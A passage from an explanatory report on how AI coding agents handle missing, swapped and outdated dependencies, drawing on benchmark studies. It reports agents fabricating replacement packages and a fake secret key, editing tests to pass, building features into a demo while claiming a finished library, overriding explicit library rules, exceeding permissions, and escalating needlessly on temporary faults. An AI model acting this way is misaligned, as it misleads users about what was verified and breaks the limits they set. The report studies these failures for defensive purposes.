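Switching to native tools was enough to stop SetupX from producing fakes. Repo2Run kept producing them until Matter replaced Repo2Run's prompt, which stresses passing the tests, and removed a reminder to pass the tests that the harness repeats after every step. Matter made both changes at once, and the new prompt was also shorter, so any of these differences could be responsible. The wording of the ban was the same throughout, so a team that copies a well-tested rule into its own harness can't assume that the rule will work there.

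These results are preliminary. The interventions were tested on two models and two impossible repositories, and only Qwen took part in the transfer experiment. Zero fabrications in 16 runs is still compatible with a true fabrication rate of up to about 17%. Matter graded runs by their test results and read only some of the logs. The contrast between 16 of 16 and 0 of 16 is too large to be chance, so the best interventions worked in these setups, but it is unknown how well they would work with other models and projects.

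### ImpasseBench and the point of sufficient evidence

Matter's experiments show how runs end but not when the agent had learned enough to stop. Chen and colleagues measured this in October 2026 with ImpasseBench. They took 102 solvable bug-fixing tasks from ten Python repositories and added faults to the agent's environment, such as a read-only disk or a missing package. Eight models attempted the tasks with a budget of 80 steps, for a total of 19,371 runs.

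For each lasting fault, Chen and colleagues defined what counts as sufficient evidence for an agent to have seen. For an unavailable dependency, the agent must have received an import error that names the missing module, and an attempt to install or download the package must have failed. The agent on the invoice task would meet this definition after its first `ModuleNotFoundError` and one refused `pip install`. A program checks the log and marks the step at which the agent meets the definition.

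Chen and colleagues use the definition to time the agent's behaviour, and it doesn't prove that repair is impossible. In ordinary work, a single failed installation would be weak evidence of that, since a brief network fault can also cause one. They could rely on the definition because they knew they had left no way to recover the package.

Six of the faults were lasting barriers that required outside help. In 98.6% of the runs with such a barrier and no special escalation tool, the agent collected sufficient evidence, taking about seven or eight steps on average. The agents then made another 38.9 tool calls on average, and 34.0% of the runs used up the whole budget.

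Chen and colleagues repeated the runs after giving the agents a tool that files a report to a human and ends the run, and instructions on when to use it. The share of runs that exhausted the budget fell to 6.7%, and the average number of calls after sufficient evidence fell to 17.5. The agents could already end a run honestly by submitting their work and marking it as unverified. The improvement apparently came from having an action meant for handing over and being told that handing over is acceptable.

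Some agents responded to a barrier by trying to exceed their permissions or interfering with the tests. All the attempts the researchers detected came after the agent had sufficient evidence. The share of runs with such an attempt fell from 3.89% to 0.68% with the reporting tool.

The models differed greatly. Kimi K2.5 exhausted its budget in 87.1% of runs without the tool, and the tool cut that by 73.3 percentage points. Qwen3-Coder-30B almost never exhausted its budget even without the tool, and it filed a report in only 19.7% of its runs.

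### Missing packages in ImpasseBench

The large improvement does not extend to missing packages. Only 33 of the tasks depend on an outside package in a suitable way, so missing packages account for just 264 of the 4,344 pairs of runs behind the overall result. In these pairs, a run ended correctly if the agent filed a report or submitted its work as unverified. This happened in 43.9% of runs without the reporting tool and 39.8% with it, a difference that could be chance. The agent filed a report in only two of the 264 runs with the tool.

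In 33 pairs, the ending was correct without the tool and incorrect with it. In 27 of these, the agent marked its work as unverified without the tool and as verified with it. GPT-5.6 Terra accounted for nine of the 33. Its visible checks tested the repair in isolation or with substitutes for the missing package, and eight of its nine final reports disclosed that the package was missing. These disclosed cases are much less serious than a hidden fake, because the user learns what the checks left out.

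Other runs look more like Matter's. In one, Gemini 3.5 Flash was repairing code from the cantools project without the reporting tool. It had sufficient evidence at step 3 but made 77 more calls before the budget ran out, including some attempts to replace the dependency.

A follow-up experiment suggests why agents rarely report a missing package. Chen and colleagues removed a dependency from each of 100 tasks in another benchmark and had Qwen3-Coder-30B attempt them in both a basic and a modified harness. The model never escalated in either, yet it produced 46 correct repairs in the basic harness and 48 in the modified one, according to official tests run in a working environment. Ten outcomes in each group remained unknown.

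An agent that can't install a package may be unable to run the tests but still able to fix the bug. The best response may then be to finish the code and state clearly that it is untested. In the invoice task, the agent could write `extract_total()` using pdfplumber's documented functions and leave the test failing until someone restores access to the server.

In both studies, a reporting tool alone did little when a package was missing. Matter's agents never used it, and those in ImpasseBench used it in fewer than 1% of runs. Matter got results by adding an explicit ban on replacements, which Chen and colleagues did not try. The evidence that escalation remedies fabrication therefore comes mainly from Matter's small experiments, and it is much weaker than the evidence that escalation remedies other lasting faults.

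### The cost of stopping too early

Agents sometimes give up on temporary faults when stopping is easier. In one ImpasseBench condition, the environment rejected two calls and then worked normally. The agent still escalated in ten of the 816 runs with the reporting tool, nine with GPT-5.6 Terra and one with Kimi K2.5. None of those ten runs had produced any code. Across the benchmark's two kinds of temporary fault, Terra's repair rate fell from 70.1% to 63.7%, but the drop was not statistically significant.

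All ten agents had hit the fault while using the file editor. Fourteen other runs by the same two models hit it there too but continued, some by retrying the editor and others by using the command line. All fourteen produced a patch, and eight of the patches passed the tests. An instruction to escalate should therefore ask the agent to retry or use another permitted route first. For a package, that could mean retrying the installation after a pause and checking whether the project's documentation names another source.

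Ten mistaken reports in 816 runs is an acceptable rate where a wrong replacement could reach customers. It may be too high for a team whose network fails several times a day and whose developers must answer every report.

The report also has to be useful to whoever receives it. Chen and colleagues had a model rate 3,149 of the reports filed at lasting barriers, and it rated 74.1% sufficient for a person to act on. Nearly all of them identified the fault and the help needed, but 35.7% described the agent's progress only partly. In a good report on the invoice task, the agent would include the failed command and its error message, say which functions are finished and that the test has not passed, and ask for access to the internal server. It would also tell the user how to check that the problem is solved, for example by running `pip install -r requirements.txt` and seeing it succeed.

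### Are impossible tasks artificial?

Matter chose packages that no agent could obtain, so the fabrication rate of 16 in 16 applies only in that situation. This limits how far the result applies to ordinary work, where most packages install without trouble. Neither study measured how often agents encounter unobtainable packages in practice.

Matter's own experiments with real projects show how much depends on this condition. Matter took three repositories from SetupX's benchmark (lark, kedro and supervision) and removed a component that the tests needed from each one. The missing components were available from public sources, and SetupX restored all three correctly. Its agent evidently doesn't fabricate missing components, at least when it can find the real ones by searching.

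In a fourth real repository, nonebot2, Matter added a test that needed a secret key the agent had no way to find. SetupX searched for the key and tried to guess it. Then it invented a key, wrote a replacement package that returned it, and changed the test's expected value to match. No rule in the prompt or the repository forbade this. Four repositories are a small sample, but the contrast suggests that fabrication depends more on whether an honest solution exists than on whether the project is a toy.

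Conditions like Matter's are also realistic. Companies keep packages on private servers, passwords expire, and vendors release some software only to registered customers. An impossible task can also arise by accident. Gomez recounts an OpenAI security evaluation in which some tasks were impossible as configured, and the agents looked for workarounds instead of reporting the defects. An agent can't tell at the outset that such a task has no solution, so what it does after a failed search matters even if such failures are rare.

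Another weakness of these experiments is that they make every replacement illegitimate, while in real projects an agent sometimes has good reason to write code to fill a gap. Eight of the 51 tasks in DeployBench require compatibility repairs, often because old research code no longer works with current compilers or libraries. An agent that refused to write any such code would fail at this work. A team that bans fake packages should say whether agents may still write code that adapts the project to a real library, and require them to report any they write.

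## Using a different library although the specified one is available

Agents also replace libraries that install without trouble. Suppose the specification requires pdfplumber, version 0.11.8 is installed, and the agent has used it to write `extract_total()`. On the sample invoice, `extract_table()` splits the table in the wrong places and puts the amount 1,284.50 in two cells, `1,2` and `84.50`, so the total is wrong and the test fails. The agent installs PyMuPDF and rewrites the function with it. Every test then passes, and the agent reports that the work is finished.

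In these cases, the agent could have used the specified library but used another, unlike cases where the package cannot be installed. There are three likely reasons. The model's training data may cover a different version of the library, the model may tend to use libraries that are common in that data, or it may have overlooked or overridden the instruction. Researchers have studied all three, but hardly any have observed an agent replacing one named third-party library with another, so most of the evidence is indirect.

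### Code written for another version

A model learns a library from the code and documentation in its training data, which may describe a release other than the installed one. For example, release 0.11.7 of pdfplumber removed two attributes. A model that learned the library from older code may use one of them, and Python then stops with an `AttributeError`. The agent can look up what version 0.11.8 offers, since its source code is on the machine. It can also conclude that pdfplumber doesn't work and try another library.

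Mismatches of this kind are common in libraries that change quickly. In *Understanding and Mitigating Library-Related Issues in LLM-Generated Code*, Majdoub, Hamid and colleagues (2026) had models including Mistral and DeepSeek write 100 Python files using LangChain, AutoGen and similar frameworks for building applications on top of language models. They found at least one faulty import in 84 of the files and counted 228 errors in total. The most frequent error, with 93 cases, was a wrong import path. The model had typically used the right library but imported a class from the wrong module. LangChain's PDF loader, for instance, had moved from `langchain.document_loaders` to `langchain_community.document_loaders`.

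The researchers chose these frameworks because they change often, so the rate for a more stable library is probably lower. They also built a system that retrieves current documentation before the model writes code and returns any errors to the model afterwards. On 300 tasks with five models, the system reduced library-related errors by 38.1% to 54.6%. Every component of the system contributed to this reduction, so the documentation accounts for only part of it.

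Majdoub and colleagues did not measure whether a model switches libraries after such an error. The closest evidence concerns agents that write their own code instead. In *Can Agents Design Libraries for Agents?* (2026), agents solved tasks with libraries that other agents had written. The researchers labelled 13,562 lines in which the agents had rebuilt something themselves, and 41% of these duplicated functions that the library already contained but that were hard to find or broken. Agents therefore do work around a library they can't use properly, although they may do so less with an established, well-documented one.

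### Familiar libraries

A model may also choose the library that was most common in its training data. *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages* (Twist, Harman and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models: GPT-4o-mini, GPT-3.5-turbo, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Llama-3.2-3B, Mistral-7B, Qwen-2.5-Coder and DeepSeek-LLM. The study gave each model 525 Python tasks that named no library and asked for a solution using at least one external library.

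NumPy, pandas and Matplotlib were the three most-used libraries for every model. Models used NumPy in 192 of the 305 tasks whose reference solutions did not use it. Each model used only 32 to 39 different libraries across all the tasks. When the researchers asked for the first code of a new database project, each model used SQLAlchemy in 99% to 100% of its answers. They also asked the models to rank the best libraries for such projects, but the rankings were a poor guide to which libraries the models then used in code.

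All eight models are now old, and they answered single prompts without a repository. Agents working in existing projects seem to vary more in the libraries they choose. In 26,760 pull requests (proposed code changes) by five coding agents, Twist and Zhang found "surprisingly broad library diversity". The existing code probably explains some of this, because an agent that extends a project mostly imports what the project already uses.

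Neither study shows that a model's preference can override an instruction, since the prompts in the first named no library and the second did not compare the agents' imports with what users had asked for. *Harness-IF* (Huang, Que and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to showing this. It tested 12 models on 60 coding tasks with many rules each and identified which rules went against the models' habits, where possible by running the tasks without the rule and recording what the models did.

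All 12 models broke rules more often when the rules opposed their habits. Compliance ranged from 72.1% to 85.9% across all rules and was 3.6 to 7.4 percentage points lower for the opposing ones. The size of the gap is uncertain because a language model judged most of the cases, and the verdicts often changed when the researchers used a different judge. But the gap also appeared for every model in the cases that a program could check. The rules covered many subjects, and the researchers give no figure for libraries. If the result holds for libraries, an agent that prefers PyMuPDF is somewhat more likely to ignore an instruction to use pdfplumber, though it would still usually comply.

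### Instructions that agents overlook or override

In a long task, the agent may have read thousands of lines of code and command output between the line that requires pdfplumber and the point where it decides how to repair the failing test. In *ContextCov*, from March 2026, Sharma distinguishes two ways agents break clear instructions. In an omission, the model doesn't attend to the instruction while it writes the code. In an override, it prioritizes something else, such as a pattern in the surrounding code or finishing the task quickly. The agents in Matter's experiments that quoted the ban on fake packages and then wrote a fake package were overriding the instruction.

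Sharma drew this distinction from example scenarios and conversations with an agent and did not count how often each case occurs. *ANCHOR*, a related benchmark that Zhu, Lei and colleagues published in October 2026, measures how often agents meet the kinds of requirements developers impose. It adds 2,836 of these, such as which files to leave alone or which tests to run, to 358 real repository tasks. The best of 19 combinations of model and harness, Claude Opus 4.8 in Cline, met 70.1% of the requirements and met everything on the checklist in 19.0% of the tasks.

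For seven other models, each run in two harnesses, a language model sorted 20,726 failures by apparent cause. The share for "misunderstood" below is what the other five leave over, and the examples apply the categories to the invoice project:

| Cause | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Not perceived | 38.2% | The agent imports PyMuPDF and shows no sign of having noticed the requirement |
| Deprioritized | 21.9% | It mentions the requirement but switches to get the test to pass |
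| Partial compliance | 14.5% | It uses pdfplumber in one module and PyMuPDF in another |
| Misunderstood | 13.3% | It takes the requirement to cover only the old modules |
| Interference by the harness | 6.9% | The harness cuts the specification from the model's input to save space |
| Limited capability | 5.2% | It tries to use pdfplumber but can't write working code with it |

"Not perceived" roughly corresponds to omission and "deprioritized" to override, so omission is more common by this count. But the labels are guesses that a model made from the text of the requirement and another model's reasons for judging that the agent had failed it. An agent that noticed a rule and silently ignored it could easily be labeled "not perceived". Zhu and colleagues warn against treating the labels as causes.

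The benchmark contains few requirements about libraries. Twelve require a particular one (for example, "Use httpx rather than requests") and 11 forbid one. Zhu and colleagues don't report compliance for these 23 separately, only the 63.9% average for a larger group of requirements on how to write the code. Another 41 requirements forbid new dependencies, and eight cover lockfiles, versions and builds. These 49 form the dependency category, which had the highest compliance of the ten categories, at 72.4%. With so few requirements, that ranking may be due to chance. Zhu and colleagues also suggest a plausible reason for it, which is that an agent can obey many prohibitions just by being cautious. An agent that installs nothing has followed "no new dependencies", but to follow "use pdfplumber" it has to get pdfplumber to work.

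Sharma also doesn't report results for library rules separately, though the examples include rules about package managers. GPT-5.2 worked on 300 bug-fixing tasks with an `AGENTS.md` file in its input, and 67.0% of its final patches broke none of the rules that a program could check. When the program reported violations to the agent during the work, the figure rose to 88.3%. The model could therefore follow many of the rules it had broken once it was told about the violations, which fits both omission and override better than a lack of ability.

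*Building to the Test* (Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz, 2026) provides the clearest experimental case of override. Two agents, one using Claude Opus 4.7 and the other GPT-5.5, were asked to rebuild a data table for web pages as a reusable library. The task description in every run required the result to consist of reusable parts, not one large demo. In 12 of the 18 runs, the agents could run 222 tests and see the names of those that failed. The tests needed a small demo application that displayed the table, and they checked only how the table behaved there.

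The six runs without access to the tests produced real but unfinished libraries, which passed between 148 and 189 tests. Of the 12 runs with access, 11 used the tests and passed 221 or 222. In seven of those 11, the agent had written at least one tested feature directly into the demo, and the library's own version of that feature was missing or never used. To confirm this, the researchers disabled the unused library functions, and the test results stayed the same. One run with GPT-5.5 produced no library, only a single 1,758-line file, but the agent's closing message described the parts of a finished library.

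This experiment is only a parallel to the invoice case, because the agents were building a library, not choosing between existing ones. In both, the tests check behaviour, while the instruction concerns which code produces it. GPT-5.5 ignored the instruction in all five runs where it used the tests, including two where the prompt warned it not to treat them as the goal. Claude did so in two of its six. Evidently, a failing test can lead an agent to ignore a requirement that no test covers, even an explicit one.

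None of this evidence isolates the effect of task length. Zhu and colleagues' definitions include instructions lost over many steps, but they don't report a separate share for them. It is still a reasonable guess that agents forget library requirements more often in long tasks.

### When the written instruction is out of date

An agent can also use the wrong library because it follows an outdated written instruction. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (Xu and Wu, October 2026) tested this on 40 small Python projects, built so that each project's instruction file no longer matched its code. For example, a file might ask for progress messages with `print` although every module used Python's `logging` module. Adding the requested feature to a project meant choosing four or five times between the file's convention and the code's. Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and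 Codex CLI with GPT-6 Sol each attempted every project twice in each of two conditions, for 320 runs in total.

In one condition, Xu and Wu added a sentence to the user's instruction file telling the agent to "follow the conventions used in the existing code" when documentation and code disagree, and to report the inconsistencies. The share of choices that matched the code rose from 4.2% without the sentence to 91.4% with it. Without the sentence, 90.1% of choices matched the outdated file.

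Claude Code mentioned the conflict in 79 of its 80 runs without the sentence but still mostly followed the file. Codex CLI seldom mentioned the conflict. In 20 of its 80 runs without the sentence, it rewrote existing, working code to match the file, removing a median of 198 lines. The projects' original tests then failed in 17 of those 20 runs. Neither agent rewrote existing code when the sentence was present.

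The conflicts that Xu and Wu describe concern conventions, such as whether to store money as whole cents, and choices within Python's standard library. None involves a third-party package, and Claude Code wasn't allowed to run pip at all. The same could still happen with a package. If the invoice team moved from PyMuPDF to pdfplumber last year but forgot to delete "Read PDFs with PyMuPDF" from `AGENTS.md`, an agent asked for a new feature might well follow that rule and bring PyMuPDF back.

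Xu and Wu found that agents followed the file in 90.1% of individual choices, while Sharma found that 67.0% of whole patches were free of violations. The two results are compatible, because an agent that follows each of four or five independent rules 90.1% of the time follows all of them in about 59% to 66% of runs.

The added sentence would backfire in a project where the file is newer than the code. A team halfway through replacing PyMuPDF may write "use pdfplumber for all new code" while most modules still import PyMuPDF. An agent that gives precedence to existing code would then choose PyMuPDF. Xu and Wu tested only projects in which the file was out of date. A team making such a change should state the exception in its instructions.

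### What changed when the agent moved to PyMuPDF

The part of `extract_total()` that reads the table changed like this:

```python
# before
with pdfplumber.open(path) as pdf:
    rows = pdf.pages[0].extract_table()

# after
with pymupdf.open(path) as doc:
    rows = doc[0].find_tables().tables[0].extract()
```

The test compares one number from one invoice. It had nothing to say about the following changes:

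- **Which table the code reads.** `extract_table()` returns the largest table on the page, while the new line takes the first one that PyMuPDF finds. On an invoice with a small table of payment details above the items, the service may now add up the wrong table.
- **Results on other invoices.** The two libraries can divide merged cells, empty cells and descriptions that run over two lines differently. The agent has seen PyMuPDF succeed on `invoice_017.pdf` and knows nothing about the rest.
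- **Errors.** A damaged or password-protected file makes each library raise its own types of exception. Code elsewhere in the service that catches pdfplumber's exceptions will miss PyMuPDF's.
- **The project's dependencies.** The service now needs a package that the specification ruled out, and pdfplumber may stay in the manifest although no code uses it any more.
- **Consistency.** If other modules read PDFs with pdfplumber, the developers must now know two libraries, and the same invoice may give different results in different parts of the service.
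- **Licence.** PyMuPDF comes on different terms, which matters for a closed-source service.

Some of these changes may be harmless or even improvements, but the agent didn't check.

### When the specified library is the worse choice

The agent may still be right that PyMuPDF is the better choice, because it has run both libraries on a real invoice and seen pdfplumber fail. Whoever wrote the specification may have picked pdfplumber from memory, without trying it on one.

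When an agent struggles with a library, the fault may lie in the library rather than in how the agent uses it. *Can Agents Design Libraries for Agents?* includes an audit of 810 solutions in which agents had written more code than the reference solution needed. It attributes 82% of these cases mainly to limitations of the library, such as functions that nearly fitted the task but couldn't be adapted. However, the auditors classified each case by the smallest change to the library that would have prevented it, a method that tends to find fault with the library, and the libraries were written by other agents.

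In the invoice case, though, the agent's evidence is weak. It tried pdfplumber on a single page with the default settings. It might have kept the amount in one cell by deriving the column borders from the alignment of the words or by giving their positions explicitly. The agent stopped at the first alternative that passed and never compared it with a tuned pdfplumber. It may also have thought of PyMuPDF first only because PyMuPDF is common in its training data.

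Even good evidence would justify only proposing the swap, not making it. To change libraries legitimately, the agent would first have to read the documentation for the installed version of pdfplumber and try the relevant settings. If the table still came out wrong, it should compare both libraries on several invoices, provided it is allowed to install PyMuPDF outside the project for a trial.

Then the agent has to ask the user. It should say which invoices pdfplumber misreads and with which settings, how PyMuPDF did on the same files, and that the switch would break the rule against new dependencies and bring in a different licence. The user can then approve the switch, refuse it or suggest something else, such as handling the few difficult invoices by hand. If the user approves, PyMuPDF becomes a requested dependency, and the agent should declare it in the manifest, update the lockfile,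 remove pdfplumber if nothing else needs it, and add tests for the invoices that prompted the change.

If nobody is there to answer, the agent can leave the pdfplumber version in place with its failing test and put the PyMuPDF version on a branch, a parallel copy of the code that doesn't affect the main one. The user can then compare the two and choose.

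## Adding packages and changing versions in real projects

Anyone can also see which dependencies agents change in ordinary work by reading the pull requests they submit to public projects on GitHub, the largest site for sharing source code. The AIDev collection contains almost a million pull requests by five agents: OpenAI Codex, Devin, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code.

Two research groups counted dependency changes in the same part of AIDev. That part has 33,596 agent pull requests to 2,807 projects with more than 100 stars (a rough sign of popularity). The groups' counts of added packages differ by a factor of about 11. Neither group recorded what users had asked for, so neither can say how many changes were unrequested.

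### Imports are common and new dependencies rare, by one count

Twist and Zhang counted new imports and new manifest entries in the 26,760 pull requests to projects in four languages. Agents imported at least one library in 29.5% of the pull requests but added a dependency in only 1.3%:

| Language | Pull requests | Import a library | Add a dependency | Packages added | Additions that state a version |
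|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TypeScript and JavaScript | 7,480 | 40.0% | 0.1% | 95 | 100.0% |
| Python | 7,190 | 37.8% | 2.8% | 1,237 | 82.5% |
| Go | 10,107 | 12.6% | 0.2% | 203 | 100.0% |
| C# | 1,983 | 45.5% | 6.1% | 593 | 46.9% |
| All | 26,760 | 29.5% | 1.3% | 2,128 | 75.0% |

The 2,128 additions come from only 345 pull requests, an average of about six each. A few of these pull requests set up new projects and added many packages at once.

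Of the additions, 75.0% state a version, which Twist and Zhang regard as good practice. Some of these versions are there because the file format requires them or a tool adds them. A Go manifest must give a version for every package, and npm's install command writes a version range by default. The low figure for C# may also be partly an artefact, because some C# projects keep all their version numbers in one central file instead of in the individual entries. A stated version can also be old or vulnerable.

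They also conclude that agents mostly add tools for testing and development, which suggests that agents are cautious about what goes into the running product. This fits C#, where the most common additions include the test libraries xUnit and Moq, but not Python, which accounts for 58% of all additions. Of the ten packages agents added most often in Python, only pytest is a testing tool. The others include requests, openai, NumPy and pandas, which programs normally need in order to run.

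### Why the two counts differ elevenfold

In the preliminary study for DepDec-Bench, Singla and colleagues analysed all 33,596 pull requests, covering seven package ecosystems. They found 53,277 dependency changes by agents, of which 45% were additions, 29.5% removals and 25.5% version updates. The additions numbered roughly 24,000, compared with Twist and Zhang's 2,128.

The choice of languages explains little of this difference. Twist and Zhang's four languages cover about 80% of the pull requests. To explain the difference, the remaining 6,836 would have to contain nearly 22,000 additions, or 3.2 each, which is 40 times the average in those four languages.

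The groups may also have read different files. Twist and Zhang ignored lockfiles because these mostly list packages that nobody chose directly. Singla and colleagues say they analysed manifests, such as `package.json`, `requirements.txt` and `pom.xml`, but they don't list every file they parsed. If they included lockfiles, a single new package could count as dozens of additions, though nothing in their paper shows that they did.

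Another possibility is that the groups count the same edit differently. If an agent adds one package to all 30 manifests in a large repository, that could count as one addition or 30. If an agent moves a manifest to another folder, a program that compares files by location will record every entry as removed and then added. The high share of removals would fit this explanation, but the paper doesn't describe how the researchers treated such cases.

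Twist and Zhang may also have missed many additions. Their program searched the changed lines, which often appear with little of the surrounding file. In a Python `requirements.txt` or a C# project file, a line that declares a package is easy to recognize on its own. But in `package.json`, the line `"lodash": "~4.17.21",` looks like any other setting unless the heading `"dependencies"` is visible, and entries in a Go manifest often can't be recognized without a heading either.

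Twist and Zhang found almost no added dependencies in two languages, TypeScript and Go. The few pull requests that did add them added an average of 11 packages each in TypeScript and 13 in Go, as one would expect if their program mainly detected newly created manifests. By their count, only nine of 7,480 TypeScript pull requests added a dependency, though 38.1% imported an external library. Twist and Zhang acknowledge that their program can miss cases when the context is incomplete. They checked 100 sets of changes per language by hand, but a sample of that size would contain hardly any additions.

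Even if agents added packages in TypeScript and Go as often as in Python, Twist and Zhang's total would rise only to about 4,900, a fifth of 24,000. The rest of the gap is unexplained, but the 1.3% figure is probably too low, and the 24,000 additions may include many that no agent decided on separately.

Both counts may also leave out large pull requests. *Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure* (Soualhi and Suleiman, 2026) reports that, in a later release of AIDev, 18.66% of the merged agent requests from June and July 2025 had no usable list of changed files. Nearly all of these were by Claude Code. The paper attributes the gap to GitHub's limits on data for very large requests, which are also the most likely to add many packages. It isn't clear how much this problem affected the earlier data.

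### Versions already known to be vulnerable

A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker can exploit, and public databases list the affected versions of each package. For every version that a pull request introduced, Singla and colleagues looked up the vulnerabilities that were already public when the request was opened. They did the same for 6,618 pull requests by humans from the same collection:

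| | Agents | Humans |
|---|---|---|
| Versions introduced by additions and updates | 37,574 | 40,110 |
| Already known to be vulnerable | 924 (2.46%) | 659 (1.64%) |
| Share of these with a patched version available | 86.58% | 83.31% |
| Share of these that need a major upgrade to reach a patched version | 36.8% | 12.9% |
| Changes that fixed a known vulnerability | 826 | 1,975 |
| Net effect (fixed minus introduced) | −98 | +1,316 |

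Agents therefore chose a vulnerable version about one and a half times as often as humans, and in most cases they could have chosen a patched release instead. The agents' vulnerable choices also tend to be harder to fix, because more of them need a major upgrade.

The table counts packages, but one version can have several vulnerabilities. Across all severity grades in the researchers' breakdown, agents introduced 2,418 vulnerabilities and fixed 1,439, while humans introduced 1,309 and fixed 2,554. By this count, the agents' net effect is −979, much worse than the table's −98. However, 23.3% of the vulnerabilities that humans introduced were critical, the most severe grade, compared with 12.0% for agents.

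None of this shows that an attacker could exploit these projects. A project may never call the faulty part of a package, or may use it only in tests.

### Are the human pull requests a fair comparison?

Singla and colleagues warn that the humans may have been working on different tasks, and their totals suggest they were. The human pull requests contain 63,785 dependency changes, an average of 9.6 each, while the agents' contain an average of 1.6. This sixfold difference would make sense if many of the human pull requests were general dependency updates. Such updates fix many vulnerabilities because that is often their purpose. An agent asked to add a button to a web page has little reason to touch a vulnerable package elsewhere in the project.

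*Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026) reports that only 3.85% of the agent pull requests in AIDev were relevant to security. There is no matching figure for human pull requests. The net effects of −98 and +1,316 are therefore weak evidence of whether agents or humans manage dependencies better.

Counting vulnerable versions per pull request reverses the result. Agents introduced 2.8 for every 100 pull requests and humans introduced ten, because the humans changed many more dependencies.

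The rates of 2.46% and 1.64% are more reliable, because they compare individual version choices. They could still partly reflect the tasks, since an agent working on an old project may need old packages. Choices within a pull request also aren't independent. An agent that copies an outdated manifest into a new folder can add dozens of vulnerable versions at once, and the researchers don't report a margin of error that accounts for this.

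The large difference in major upgrades, 36.8% against 12.9%, suggests that agents often pick releases from an older major version of a package, as one would expect if models reproduce version numbers from their training data.

### Version numbers from memory

Sharma and colleagues observed this more directly, because their tasks let the agent choose the version. Without their tool for checking versions, Claude Code with Claude Opus 5.5 declared a stale version in 42 of the 146 runs that used the expected package (29%). OpenCode with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did so in 54 of 139 (39%).

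Thirty of the stale runs for each agent involved GitHub Actions, a service that builds and tests projects automatically from ready-made steps. It has no install command that looks up the latest version of a step, so the agents wrote the version from memory, and it was out of date every time. For example, they wrote `actions/checkout@v4` when the latest release was 7.0.1. Without the GitHub Actions runs, the stale rate is 10% for Claude Code and 22% for OpenCode.

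Neither agent declared a stale version of a Python or npm package in any run. The agents mostly used commands such as `uv add` and `npm install`, which find the latest release in the registry and write it to the manifest. When an agent wrote a Python entry by hand, it used an open range that accepts the latest release.

The agents differed most with Maven, a build tool for Java whose manifest they edited by hand. Claude Code checked the registry first in 24 of 30 runs and had six stale runs. OpenCode checked it first in only 14, mostly for a single framework, and had 19 stale runs. In all three runs of one task, OpenCode declared version 5.11.4 of the test library JUnit Jupiter when 6.1.3 was available.

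Looking up the version doesn't always help. OpenCode twice used a search service whose index was out of date. In another run, it found that the latest release of a MySQL database driver was 26.7.0 and chose 9.7.0 anyway, "for predictability". The maintainers had just changed their numbering scheme, so the jump may have looked suspicious.

A stale version isn't necessarily vulnerable, and Sharma and colleagues didn't measure how many of the stale versions were. Their results still suggest a cause for the pattern in the pull requests. Agents tend to declare old versions when they write the version number from memory, and do so much less often when a tool supplies it.

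### A pin that makes the tests pass and blocks a later package

Agents can also choose an old version to get rid of an error. Suppose the invoice service has a small reporting function that someone wrote for NumPy 1:

```python
# report.py
import numpy as np

def mean_total(totals):
    return np.array(totals, dtype=np.float_).mean()
```

The manifest contains `numpy>=1.24`, which also accepts NumPy 2. A developer refreshes the lockfile, and NumPy moves from 1.26.4 to a 2.x release. NumPy 2 removed `np.float_`, so the function raises an `AttributeError` and its test fails. The developer asks an agent to fix the test.

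The agent could replace `np.float_` with `np.float64`, which works in both versions. It could also leave the code alone and edit the manifest:

```
# before
numpy>=1.24

# after
numpy>=1.24,<2
```

pip then installs 1.26.4 again, and the test passes. The developer asked for a working test, but the agent has also reversed the move to NumPy 2, and nobody told it to do that.

Three months later the team wants to add a forecasting package, here called `cashflow`, whose current release requires `numpy>=2`. pip now needs a version *v* of NumPy that satisfies both conditions:

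- 1.24 ≤ *v* < 2, for the invoice service
- *v* ≥ 2, for `cashflow`

No such version exists, and pip can't install one copy of NumPy for each, because a Python environment can hold only one version of a package. *Package Managers à la Carte* (2026), a formal treatment of how installers choose versions, calls this restriction version uniqueness. npm can often install two versions of a package side by side, so this kind of conflict is more typical of Python.

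The outcome is less obvious if an older release of `cashflow` still accepts NumPy 1, because pip may install that release without an error. The team then gets an outdated package, possibly with known vulnerabilities, and has no reason to connect it with a repair from three months earlier.

To use the current release, the team must remove the pin and adapt its code to NumPy 2 after all. By then more of the code may depend on NumPy 1, since all code written in the meantime ran on that version.

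### Why restoring the old version is tempting

The error message in the NumPy example contains the recommended fix, `np.float64`, and a competent agent would probably use it. But many upgrades break a project in ways that are much harder to trace.

*Who Broke Me?* (Chen, Bi and colleagues, 2026) describes a chat plug-in that upgraded lodash, a JavaScript library of helper functions, from version 3 to version 4. In the old version, `_.sample()` with a count of 3 returned three random elements. In the new version, it ignores the count and returns only one. The call still ran, but six tests failed with messages that didn't mention lodash.

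The researchers collected 100 upgrades of this kind in a benchmark called BBCBench. The median difference between the old and new library versions was 115,866 lines, far too much for an agent to read. Two low-priced models were tested on the repairs. The agent didn't consult the upgraded library's documentation or source code in 61.3% of runs with qwen3-coder and 83.0% of runs with GLM-4.5-Air. In about two thirds of the failed runs, it never identified the function that had changed.

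The tests are known to have passed with the old version, and an agent in this position can go back to it with one edit, without understanding what went wrong.

Chen and colleagues tried to make the proper repair easier by running the failing test under both library versions and recording which calls returned different values. They then gave the agent the most suspicious call and the related library changes. The average pass rate rose from 49.7% to 58.0% with qwen3-coder and from 60.0% to 67.3% with GLM-4.5-Air.

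### When a pin is justified

Some pins are the right choice. Suppose the invoice service also needs `scanlib`, an invented package that reads scanned invoices, and its latest release works only with NumPy 1. The obstacle is now in someone else's code, and rewriting `report.py` would not remove it. Until the maintainers of `scanlib` support NumPy 2, the project has to stay below it. A good entry in the manifest gives the reason and says when the restriction can go:

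```
numpy>=1.24,<2  # scanlib 3.1 needs NumPy 1; remove when it supports 2
```

If the manifest previously accepted NumPy 2, the agent should still ask before narrowing the range. The team may prefer to drop `scanlib`.

Both agents in the study by Sharma and colleagues had this kind of reason for pinning golang.org/x/tools, a set of tools for working with Go code. Human developers pin packages too. *When Should Dependency Updates Invoke Repair Agents?* (2026) notes that after an automated tool updates a package, the repair often comes in a later change with a title such as "pin eslint".

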